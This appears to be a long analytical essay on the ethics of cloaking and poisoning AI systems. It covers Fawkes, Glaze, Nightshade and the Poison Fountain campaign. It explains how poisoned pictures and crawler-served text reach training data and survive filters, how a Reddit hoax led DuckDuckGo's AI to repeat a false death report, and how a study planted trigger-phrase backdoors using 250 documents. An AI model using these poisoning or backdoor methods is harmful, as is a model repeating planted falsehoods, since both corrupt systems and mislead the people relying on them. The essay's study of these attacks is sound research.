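The limit ρ keeps the change nearly invisible to people. A model that learns from the cloaked pictures associates Alice's name with features close to the other person's. When a street camera later films Alice's real face, her features are far from those the model has linked to her name, so the model identifies her as the person whose features are closest.

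Shan and colleagues reported that cloaking protected users at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the tracker had trained its model. With the help of a decoy identity, it still worked more than 80% of the time when half the tracker's pictures of the user were uncloaked. They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They gave each service 50 cloaked photographs of one of the researchers, then tested it on 32 uncloaked ones. None of the services recognized the researcher when the 50 photographs carried the stronger type of cloak. A weaker type gave complete protection against Microsoft, 34% against Amazon and none against Face++. Because these tests used only one person's photographs, they are weak evidence of how well cloaking would protect other people.

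Even when Fawkes works, it puts strangers at the same risk as a disguise that imitates another person, because the model identifies Alice as somebody else instead of failing to identify her. A system that reports "no match" when the nearest face isn't close enough would reduce this risk.

### Why published photographs stay exposed

Alice has to choose a cloak before she posts a picture, and she can't change it once a company has copied the file. The company can choose its software later and replace it as often as it likes, while Alice's face changes slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that, for this reason, any such tool will fail.

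Researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one celebrity stood in for a user whose only pictures online were cloaked. The tools worked against an ordinary facial recognition model, which had error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for unprotected ones.

A company that knows about the cloaking tools can defeat them immediately. It runs the public program on photos of people it can already identify, then trains its model to treat the cloaked and uncloaked versions as the same person. After this training, a model recognized people who used the tools as reliably as it recognized everyone else.

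A company can defeat the photo-cloaking tool Fawkes, without ever having heard of it, by waiting for better recognition models. The version of Fawkes released in July 2020 failed against MagFace, a model published in March 2021. An April 2021 update defeated some widely used models but not MagFace, and it couldn't protect pictures already posted with the old cloak. One model made errors every time when all of a user's photographs had the new cloak, but only 6% of the time when half had the old cloak and half the new one. A single uncloaked picture online also greatly weakened the protection.

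These experiments used curated photographs, which made the company's task easier. But they also made it harder by counting only a correct first guess as a success, whereas police looking for a suspect may be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. The argument about timing holds regardless of these choices, provided that companies keep the pictures and recognition software continues to improve.

Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the Fawkes team reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft's facial recognition service had been training against its cloaks, and released a fix. More than 840,000 people had downloaded the program by May 2022, and it remained available in early 2026. Ben Zhao, one of its creators, told UChicago CS that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought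 such tools would be significant in the long run.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests mostly support the pessimists. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Fawkes at its middle setting, along with two other tools. When Amazon's and Face++'s services compared faces before and after protection, most pairs still scored above the threshold for a match. Ordinary image compression, which social networks apply to uploads, also weakened Fawkes. Wang and colleagues are promoting a rival tool that replaces the face with a synthetic one, so they have an interest in this result, but it agrees with the earlier findings. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that faces rebuilt from the stored features of Fawkes-cloaked pictures still often got past a recognition system.

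*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, November 2026) offered an explanation for why laboratory results had looked so good. Deployed systems find the face, line up its main points with a template, and crop the picture. Of the 13 protection methods in the paper's survey, only the earliest did this in its makers' tests. Most of the others used the whole photograph or a rough box around the face.

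Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same protected photographs through a realistic process. The success rate of a standard alteration method fell from 54.8% to 24.4% on older recognition models and from 40.9% to 1.9% on three newer ones. Their own stronger method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0% on the older models. Commercial services were harder to fool than the usual laboratory test suggested. The standard method succeeded 72% of the time in that test, but only 13.1% of the time against Face++ and 8% against Amazon. They did not test Fawkes again.

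They also found that designers can recover much of the loss by including the alignment step when they compute the alteration, which added 24 to 58 percentage points of protection on the newer models. *Protego* (2025) describes another tool that kept working after blurring, compression and resizing. The paper argues that retraining on protected faces would be impractical for a large search engine because it would require manual labeling. That doesn't answer Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, whose trainer avoids manual labeling by cloaking pictures that already have labels. Better design can improve protection against current software, but it can't update photographs that companies have already stored.

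Tools that protect portraits against deepfakes have a similar weakness. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that shrinking the picture is enough to defeat most of them.

### When weak protection puts people in danger

Some people avoid face recognition by keeping their pictures off the internet. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that these people lose privacy if they start posting because they trust the cloaking tool Fawkes. Cloaking can also draw attention. The same researchers trained a detector that found cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, and they warn that police might target the people who posted them. A dissident whose cloak fails is worse off than if she had not used one, because it also reveals that she wanted to hide.

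Someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway loses little by trying these tools. None of these studies measured how many users changed their behavior, so the total harm is unknown. But the people most likely to change it are those with the most to fear, so toolmakers have a duty to be blunt. They should name the systems they tested and the date, say that protection may lapse without warning, and advise anyone in danger not to post at all. Shan and colleagues did caution that users rarely control every picture of themselves, and suggested removing name tags and using deletion rights, but a frightened person may still remember "95%" better than the conditions attached to it.

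Reliability also affects whether an attack passes the tests of necessity and proportion. If a cloak no longer protects Alice, it has no benefit to weigh against the risk that software will mistake her for someone else.

### Correcting an unfair decision from outside

Other people want an AI system to stop misreading them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, May 2026) describes a hypothetical photo-sharing site where software labels every upload for use in search. The software mislabels some users' pictures more often than others', so fewer people find them. Earlier proposals for collective action mostly had users alter the data a platform learns from, which helps only if the platform retrains on it. In this paper, users alter only what they submit to a finished model.

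Members of the group first send public pictures to the platform and record its answers. They use the answers to train copies of the model, and then compute one small change for each label that the platform often gets wrong. A member whose picture belongs under that label adds the change before uploading. The calculation reverses the usual adversarial example:

minimize average loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

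Here y is the correct label, which the change makes more likely instead of less likely.

Bhange and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 categories. They also used FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs of faces, where the model had to label gender. The disadvantaged group was the 10% of categories on which the model did worst or, for FairFace, the worst 10% of combinations of gender with race or age. In some runs this weakness arose by itself, and in others the researchers created it by withholding most of the training examples for certain groups. The tests didn't involve real users or commercial platforms.

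On CIFAR-100, the researchers compared the shared changes with those made by 1,000 simulated users acting alone. Each user submitted altered versions of one picture until the label was right or the allowance ran out.

| Requests allowed per user | Correct labels, acting alone | Correct labels, sharing changes | Total requests, acting alone | Total requests, sharing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
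| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 91,817 | 500 |
| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 574,971 | 1,869 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 1,508,935 | 14,293 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 2,303,648 | 22,000 |

When each person could make up to 2,500 requests, three to six members could gather enough answers to match what all 1,000 achieved separately. With more requests, people acting alone did better because each could tailor the change to a single picture. A more efficient solo method also narrowed the group's advantage.

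Few attacks on AI systems are easier to sympathize with than this one, since the platform presumably wants correct labels too. But the method corrects labels only if people use it honestly. On FairFace, the change for one gender label also pushed 65% to 85% of the faces with the other label toward it. Bhange and colleagues add that some critics regard labeling gender from faces as harmful in itself, in which case greater accuracy would not remove the harm. They also tried a standard defense against adversarial examples, which reduced the benefit of the changes and made the model less accurate for the disadvantaged group even when nobody was trying to fool it.

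### Brunton and Nissenbaum's defense of obfuscation

The best-known moral defense of misleading a surveillance system is Brunton and Nissenbaum's 2015 book *Obfuscation*. Slate (2015) quotes their definition of obfuscation, the deliberate use of "ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to interfere with surveillance. One of their examples is software that sends Google false searches so that the company can't work out a person's real interests. Cloaked photographs and patterned glasses also fit the definition.

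According to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, the scholars under review recommend fooling these systems when people can't opt out, face a party with much more information and power, don't know what it does with their data, don't trust it, and lack adequate safeguards.

The main argument borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society must give special weight to its worst-off members. Brunton and Nissenbaum count people under surveillance among the less well-off, because they can't tell how the data affects their lives and have no power to set terms. A just society should therefore let them obfuscate within ethical limits, even if this somewhat disadvantages those who hold the data. *Remain in light*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, prefers another of their arguments, which draws on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when they live under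 someone else's arbitrary will. On this view, a company wrongs people by having the power to identify any passer-by, even before it misuses that power.

The argument from Rawls has a gap, because knowing less than the other side doesn't always make someone badly off. A rich man who evades taxes doesn't know how the tax office's software selects returns for inspection, but he isn't one of society's worst-off members. Pettit's idea handles this case better, because a tax office that answers to a legislature and the courts doesn't exercise arbitrary power.

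Brunton and Nissenbaum respond to charges that obfuscation is dishonest, wasteful, a form of free riding and a way of polluting data. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, they concede that obfuscation is lying. The review argues that they overstate the need for it and understate its drawbacks.

A man who feeds false data to a free website can be accused of free riding, because he uses a service that depends on other people's accurate data without contributing his own. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that the existing arrangement already fails the worst-off, so he isn't breaking a fair bargain. This reply works well for face recognition by private companies, because a passer-by receives nothing from Clearview AI in return for the use of her face. It works less well for a camera that helps police find an armed man in a station, because everyone there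 benefits, including those who have made themselves unrecognizable.

Offenders can use these tools too, and a free program can't distinguish an oppressed user from one hiding from a warrant. How much this matters depends on how much a tool adds to what offenders can already do. Cloaking photographs adds little if the police have an unaltered one of the suspect. A burglar can already wear an ordinary mask, but a disguise that fools software without alarming a guard would help him more.

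The most serious objection is that obfuscation interferes with lawful systems under democratic control, and this objection largely holds under the book's own conditions. If people have a real way to appeal, and judges or legislators can stop abuse, safeguards exist and the power is no longer arbitrary. But the safeguards have to work in practice, so a law that nobody enforces doesn't remove the case for obfuscation.

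In an earlier paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, Brunton and Nissenbaum say obfuscation can succeed merely by making it slower or more expensive to separate good data from bad. A cloak that works for a year could meet this standard for someone whose danger will soon pass, but it does much less for someone who will need to stay hidden for decades.

### A protest, a border gate and a hiring filter

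Police cameras at a protest often meet the conditions for obfuscation, particularly if the police keep records of peaceful marchers. Cloaking photographs doesn't help, however, when the police search identity photographs that the marchers never had a chance to cloak. Patterned glasses may fool the cameras on the day but fail when someone analyzes the footage again later. An organizer who hands them out should warn marchers of this, because a marcher who could lose her job or her visa might prefer to cover her face properly or stay away. The case for a disguise is weaker when the police are looking for a specific threat.

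An automated border gate compares a traveler's face with her passport photograph. An honest traveler gains nothing by preventing a match, since the gate stays shut and an officer checks her instead. Fooling the software mainly helps someone carrying another person's passport. A foreigner can't vote in the country she is entering, so democratic control may reassure her less than it does a citizen. But if she is worried about what the government does with her picture, defeating the match won't stop the camera from storing it.

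The gate may instead wrongly reject some travelers more often because of their faces. A shared correction would be dangerous, because a change that makes the software more likely to report a match could also help impostors. These travelers need an officer who will check them promptly and not treat the rejection as grounds for suspicion.

Suppose a hiring filter ranks women's applications below equally good ones from men. An applicant who rewords her résumé so that the software reads it properly, without saying anything false, deceives nobody. If she invents a degree, she commits fraud, however unfair the filter is. Collective action of the kind Bhange and colleagues describe is harder to judge because it requires its members to know the right answer. A user knows whether her picture shows a dog, but whether an applicant deserves an interview is disputed. A change that pushes every member's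 application toward "interview" would help weak candidates as well as strong ones.

Interviews are also limited in number. Bhange and colleagues note that a platform may have different incentives when the harm comes from how it distributes a scarce resource. Other applicants also have a stake. If one woman gains an interview, a better-qualified man may lose it, or another woman the filter also underrated. Men could use the same change once it leaked.

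The group could make better use of its copy of the model by testing it for bias, since a copy reproduces the original's biases along with its decisions. The women could run matched applications through it and report any gap between the sexes to the company or a regulator. They would have to confirm the gap on the real filter, because a copy can differ greatly from the original. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the copies agreed with the original on no more than about 42% of pictures. A complaint also takes time, and an applicant who needs work this month can meanwhile reword her résumé truthfully.

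## May artists poison images that AI companies take without consent?

Illustrators and photographers post pictures for people to look at, but many object when AI companies copy those pictures from the web to train image generators, which the companies rarely ask permission to do. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, which made Fawkes, has released two free programs that alter a picture before its owner posts it. Glaze masks an artist's style so that a model has trouble learning to imitate it. Nightshade alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns a false link between a word and a picture, which can spoil the results for anyone who uses that word in a prompt.

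### How Glaze masks a style

People usually imitate a living artist by fine-tuning a general image generator, such as the freely available Stable Diffusion, on the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 pictures and 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card can be enough. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user copied the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away.

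Glaze works much like Fawkes, but it disguises an art style instead of a face. It makes a barely visible change to a picture that moves its features toward those of a different style. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model represents as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on such portraits and then asks for the artist's style should get something recognizably different.

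Shan and colleagues relied mainly on artists to judge the results, because success at copying a style is a matter of opinion. In their surveys, 93% of artists rated Glaze's protection successful, and 92% found the changes too small to spoil the value of their work. When an artist cloaked only a quarter of her online pictures, 87.2% still rated the protection successful. The respondents came through artists' organizations and professional networks, so they probably wanted the tool to work more than most people would. Glaze also does little for a style that a generator learned in its main training, such as Van Gogh's or a popular anime style, because it only interferes with later fine-tuning.

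### How Nightshade links a word to the wrong picture

An image generator learns what "dog" means from pictures with that word in or near their captions. The crude way to poison it is to post pictures of cats captioned "dog". Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade research, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that people and programs can easily spot such a mismatch. Nightshade therefore keeps the caption true and changes the picture. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of a car. An artist labels her drawing "car", and the program adds a faint pattern that makes a model interpret it as a cow. After training on enough of these drawings, the model produces animals with four legs and a tail when someone asks for a car.

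Poisoning images is harder than making an ordinary adversarial example. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that an ordinary adversarial example has to influence one decision by a finished classifier, while the artist has to influence the future training of a model whose design she doesn't know.

Relatively few poisoned pictures can affect one concept because even a huge training collection contains few pictures of most things. The Nightshade paper found that, in a commonly used collection, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.04% of the images. In a set of 600,000 images, that is fewer than 240. If 100 poisoned pictures were added to 240 good ones, they would make up 29% of what the model saw for that concept. In the paper's experiments, models produced the wrong subject 70% to 80% of the time after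 training with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. Fewer than 100 could corrupt a single prompt in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The damage also spread to related words.

These counts don't apply directly to a company's full training run. For the larger models, the program's makers continued training a finished model on a smaller batch of new pictures, so the poisoned pictures had fewer clean ones to compete with. One artist with ten drawings of cars also won't achieve much alone. The user guide says the attack is strongest when everyone alters pictures of the same thing in the same way, which is why the program assigns the false meaning itself.

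The makers present Nightshade as a way to make it expensive to ignore artists' wishes. An artist can join an opt-out list or put a do-not-scrape notice on her website, but in a statement that MediaNama (2024) published, the makers called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable", since nobody can say with confidence who has ignored them. Nightshade is supposed to add a small cost to every picture taken without permission. Scraping stays cheaper for a company only as long as, for each picture:

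cost of checking and cleaning + expected damage from missed poison < price of a license

If many artists poison their work, licensing becomes attractive to AI companies. The poisoning tool's makers say they don't aim to break models, but their experiments showed that poisoning a moderate number of separate prompts could leave a model unable to produce usable pictures of anything. Some artists welcome that prospect. In an MIT Technology Review article that AIPressRoom reposted, the illustrator Eva Toorenent said AI companies would "think twice" if taking artists' work could destroy their entire model.

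### Does an artist owe scrapers usable pictures?

The argument for both tools starts from an artist's control over her own work. She decides whether to publish a picture and in what form, and she doesn't agree to every other use by showing it to visitors. Many artists see the issue this way. In the first Glaze survey, which drew 1,207 responses, mostly from professional artists, a major concern was the use of their work without permission or payment, more than the existence of AI art. One participant would have had "no problem" with it if companies had asked and paid.

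Artists also have few good alternatives. More than 95% of those in the survey posted their work online, and 53% of these had started posting less or expected to. Of the artists cutting back or expecting to, 55% thought this would significantly affect their careers, because many find customers through their online portfolios. Lawsuits take years, and rulings are hard to enforce across borders. Toorenent told MIT Technology Review that opt-out schemes put artists through a burdensome process and still leave the companies with all the power. If that is right, artists can fairly claim to need another way to protect themselves.

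Tuovinen and Halunen add that even if scraping is lawful, creators have no obligation to cooperate with it. This seems right. A baker may lawfully study the cakes in a rival's window, but the rival doesn't have to arrange them to help him. Likewise, an artist may post a picture that pleases people but is useless for training.

This argument applies fully to Glaze, because the imitator ends up with a model that can't do what he wanted and nobody else loses anything. It applies only partly to Nightshade, which does more than withhold useful data. Nightshade plants false associations that make the model worse than it was, and a right not to help somebody doesn't include a right to damage what he has built. To defend Nightshade, its users must also claim that a company takes strangers' pictures at its own risk, particularly if the strangers have told it not to.

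Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, as The Week's *Nightshade* reports. The comparison supports artists' right to alter their own images, since people may season their own lunch as they like. But the hot sauce harms the thief, while Nightshade may harm a customer who has never scraped a website, such as someone who asks a poisoned generator for a car and gets a cow.

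### Customers, small developers and the courts

The strength of the objection about customers depends on what goes wrong. A designer who gets a cow instead of the image she asked for sees the mistake at once and can try another generator, so she loses some time and perhaps her subscription fee. Poisoned medical data could kill a patient. Spillover into related words is more troubling than the cow because those errors may be harder to notice. The customer's loss still matters, but the company is responsible for a good part of it, because it chose its data, can test the model before selling it, and can go back to an earlier version.

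Shan acknowledged to Keegan that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it worth accepting because artists have so little power against large companies. That imbalance is a good reason to side with artists against the companies, but a weaker reason to harm customers, who have no more power over the training data than the artists do.

Shan's answer was partly about misuse by other companies, which the technique also permits. A carmaker could poison its pictures so that a generator drew its cars whenever anyone asked for a luxury car. It would be using other people's models for advertising, and the argument from consent would not justify that. Disney could make generators replace its characters with generic ones. This is closer to an artist's use of poisoning, though Disney has lawyers and bargaining power that a freelance illustrator lacks.

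Developers of openly available and research models also train on scraped pictures, often from LAION, a public collection of 5 billion captioned images that does not filter out copyrighted work. An artist's complaint about consent therefore applies to them too, even if they charge nothing. But some developers ask permission, or use only pictures their owners have released under an open license. An artist who poisons pictures and then offers them under a license that invites reuse deceives the people who respected her wishes. She should not use Nightshade on any picture she has given others permission to use, including those she uploads to shared archives.

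Courts may decide that training on published pictures is lawful. That would make it harder to call scraping theft, and so harder to justify doing damage in return. Artists would still be free not to provide good data, so Glaze would be as defensible as before. But Nightshade would resemble an attempt to enforce a rule that the legal system had considered and rejected. Himma objects to this kind of private veto in a working democracy.

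An artist who uses Nightshade would be easier to defend if she gave a warning. The user guide advises against labeling pictures as poisoned, because developers would find them and filter them out. Yet Shan told Keegan that artists "also win" when a company filters out their pictures, because the company has stopped using them. A label therefore serves an artist who only wants her work left alone, and secrecy makes sense mainly for someone who wants poisoned pictures to get into the training data. The artist could post a notice on her website that forbids training and says some of the pictures are altered, without identifying which. A company that copied them anyway would have little reason to complain that it was deceived.

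### How researchers defeated the tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They chose five historical and five living artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and acted as a forger who had only the protected pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures unaltered, then again with four methods of weakening the protection. Most of these methods clean the pictures with ordinary image software before training.

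For each artist they requested ten pictures, such as "a shoe" or "an astronaut riding a horse". Five paid raters compared each result with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals, once for quality and once for style. The score is a simple fraction:

success rate = judgments that prefer the forgery from protected art ÷ all 50 judgments

A very strong tool would keep the forger near 0%. At 50%, the raters have no preference between the two, so the protection has made no difference.

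Against Glaze, 30% of the forgeries beat the comparison picture even though the researchers did nothing to remove the cloak. They only used a standard training program that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own tests, which imply at most 10% on the same measure. With the best cleaning method, the median success rate was at least 40% for every tool. The rates were similar for living artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), which counts against the suggestion that such attacks work only on famous painters the model already knows. A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best picture each time beat the unprotected comparison, but that comparison got only one attempt.

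Ten artists is a small sample, and the protection varied widely among them. The raters were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people's opinions matter because ordinary people may buy the imitations. A high score also doesn't always mean a convincing forgery. For some artists, the model produced poor imitations even from unprotected originals, so a forger could match the comparison picture without capturing the style.

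In its response, The Glaze Project confirmed that cleaning had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second. It objected that cleaning removes details of the art along with the cloak, especially in faces and textured work. Cleaning does less damage to smooth pictures with flat colors, where cloaks are also most visible. Cartoonists may therefore get the least protection even though cloaks change the look of their work the most.

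A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to Nightshade. The researchers used the public programs to make examples of protected pictures, then trained a model to recognize and subtract the changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean pictures as poisoned. The same model could recognize poison from more than one tool.

LightShed undermines Shan's point about filtering, because a company that can clean a poisoned picture doesn't need to discard it. But a company that finds Nightshade in a picture also has good evidence that the owner doesn't want the picture used for training. If it cleans the picture and trains on it anyway, it can no longer say it didn't know the owner objected.

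### Did publishing the attacks harm artists?

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of the tools before publication, and The Glaze Project thanked them and released an update, version 2.1. They still disagreed sharply about what the findings meant. Hönig and colleagues warned that insecure tools can lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze Project took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answered that antivirus programs and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. It added that most artists understand they will have to keep updating.

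As with Fawkes, the answer depends on what an artist would have done without the tool. An artist who must post her portfolio anyway loses little if Glaze fails and benefits if it stops some careless forgers. Others may rely on it more. Autumn Beverly had taken her work offline after finding it in LAION, and told MIT Technology Review that Glaze and Nightshade had given her the confidence to post again. The warning from Hönig and colleagues applies directly to her. Nobody has counted how many artists are in Beverly's position, but the survey suggests that many were at least thinking about withdrawing.

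Nicholas Carlini, a coauthor of the 2024 paper who worked at Google DeepMind, defended its timing after Zhao criticized Carlini on a chat server with 15,000 members. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) argues that researchers should delay disclosing a flaw only if someone can repair it. A website's owner can fix a bug for all visitors at once, but nobody can repair the cloak on a picture that others have already copied. Each day of silence would therefore have let more artists post pictures with protection that was already broken.

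That is a persuasive reason to tell artists that Glaze had failed. It is a weaker reason to explain how to defeat it, because a published method can help a forger who would never have worked it out. Hönig and colleagues answer that their best methods used tools that were available before Glaze came out, and that low-skilled forgers could have found them. The added harm is therefore probably small, though no one has measured it. An announcement without the method would also have been easy to dismiss, because the makers had already tested Glaze against similar methods and reported success.

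The University of Cambridge said the LightShed researchers publicized their work so that creative people would know about major problems with the protections, and Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten* quotes the team calling it "primarily an awareness effort". According to LightShed's website, however, the team shares its code only on request and only for research. That restriction doesn't hurt artists, and it makes removing the protections from images in bulk slightly less convenient for others. It can't do much more, because anyone with the public protection programs can produce the same training examples.

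### Adoption and newer tools by 2026

TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* reports that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times by mid-2025. That count includes repeat installations and doesn't measure how many protected pictures are online. The Glaze Project has made Glaze available through a website for artists without powerful computers, and in December 2025 it announced a nonprofit called ETCH.

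80 Level points out in *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* that only AI developers could say definitively whether Glaze and Nightshade have affected commercial models. OpenAI's use of the word "abuse" shows that it considers the tools hostile, but not that they have harmed its models. The tools also can't protect pictures that companies collected before an artist started using them. When ChatGPT users began producing images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli in March 2025, cloaking new Ghibli pictures could not have removed a style the model could already reproduce. OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, which partly protects them without any change to their pictures, but only as long as the company keeps the block.

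Researchers have continued to build protections for art and photographs. *BlurGuard* (2025) aims to protect photographs from malicious AI editing, using noise meant to be hard to detect as well as hard to see. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such tools, describes several designed to withstand attempts to remove the protective noise: StyleGuard for artists' styles, MetaCloak for pictures of particular people or objects, and AntiPure for images that are cleaned and then used for training. Work on faster protection, including *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), was still appearing in November 2026.

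VentureBeat reported that the Glaze team also planned a defense for video, and Hönig and colleagues cite research versions for video and audio, which they expect to have the same weakness as Glaze. Music can be changed in ways a listener may not hear. Writing is harder to protect this way, because a reader notices a changed word much more easily than a viewer notices a changed pixel.

Meanwhile, attackers have needed less and less skill. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can remove many kinds of protection, sometimes better than specialized attacks can.

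For Glaze, this mostly means artists should expect less from it. For Nightshade, it also changes who is likely to be harmed. A large company can afford to check and clean billions of pictures, while a university group or a volunteer project may lack the money or not think to do it. If the companies that artists most want to deter can remove the poison, more of the remaining damage will fall on developers with fewer resources, and artists have less reason to choose Nightshade over Glaze.

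## Is poisoning AI models at large protest or sabotage?

An artist who uses Nightshade poisons her own pictures, which mainly damages how a model responds to the words that describe them. Other opponents of AI want to make models worse at everything, so they publish false text and faulty code for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Some supporters compare this with the civil disobedience of the American civil rights movement. Critics answer that it will harm the people who rely on AI systems.

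### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the best-known campaign of this kind, became public in January 2026. According to Futurism, which drew on an interview in The Register, the campaign says on its website that it agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." One of the anonymous organizers told The Register that members of the group work for major US AI companies, a claim that rests on that person's word.

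The campaign depends on website owners. It asks them to hide links on their pages or set up their servers to send crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which responds to each request with a new page of faulty material.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed the campaign on Reddit, where its developer opened a forum in February 2026 and posted instructions for common web servers. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions of the program that generates the poison. Each took effect at once on every participating site, without the owners doing anything. Someone who joins therefore lets an anonymous stranger decide what her website serves to crawlers from then on.

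The campaign looks more like one person's project than a mass movement. The developer wrote 54% of the forum's posts with a known author and 23% of its comments. Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI across 25 Reddit forums. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning, though that figure excludes most posts about Nightshade.

Some website owners use the material more selectively. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for discussion forums, hides links to the poison from human readers. By default, it also tells crawlers to avoid the poison through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages they should not visit. A crawler that obeys the file won't download the poison. Poison Fountain's own server returns generated material even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so it gives no such warning.

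### How much of the poison gets through

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68% of those. One news item that looked normal at a glance described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that doesn't exist. One piece of code, which also looked normal at a glance, wrote an empty value when it had data to save and tried to save the data when there was none.

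Poison can affect a model only if a crawler stores it and the AI developer's cleaning process keeps it. Commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect, so the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training sets. From January to June 2026, it had stored 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the Poison Fountain developer's own server. It had stored nothing from the one independent site the researchers could identify. For comparison, two of the monthly collections in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, hold more than 443 million documents.

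The researchers then ran the poison through four published cleaning processes.

| Cleaning process | Poison Fountain output kept | Unfiltered material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% of files from GitHub |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% of web pages |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% of web pages |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% of web pages |

In two of the rows, poisoned text did better against the filters than ordinary web pages, largely because the filters require English and most of those pages were in other languages. The filters check form, such as punctuation and the proportion of symbols, and none removed a document for being false. The result for code applies only if someone first uploads the poison to a site such as GitHub, because StarCoder2 takes its material from code repositories. A tool called Slopinator already does this.

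Zhang and colleagues showed that the poison can reach training data and survive cleaning. They did not train a model on it, so their work does not show that it has damaged anything.

### A Reddit hoax in the search results

A second campaign, the Reddit group r/poisonai, had a visible success in June 2026. The group started that January and had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer. It calls itself the world's leading source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information" and publishes absurd news for AI systems to repeat. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* gives the example of a made-up ruling by the US food regulator that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup.

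Its members also spread a story that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. A site called WKNA49 presented the story as news, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature repeated it to people who asked whether the president was dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer.

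This probably didn't involve training data, although many reports called it data poisoning. DuckDuckGo explains that when someone asks a question, Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and writes a short answer from what it finds. A false page can therefore change the answer without changing the model. The security writer Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That speed suggests live search, despite the post's title, because developers don't train a new model in a day.

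This difference affects the ethics because a search company can drop a false page as soon as it learns about it, and an answer with links lets the reader check the source. False material in training data may stay in a model for as long as people use it, with no link to show where it came from. But a false page can reach the public the day it is posted. The rabies story did little damage because it was ridiculous and easy to disprove. A plausible lie about a polling station's opening hours could do more harm, even if the search company corrected it by evening.

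### What 250 documents did

Supporters of poisoning often cite an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In an April 2026 article republished by Stuff, Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University wrote that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of AI models "of any size", but the experiment supports a narrower claim.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained 72 models in all, three for each configuration. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. They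 wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

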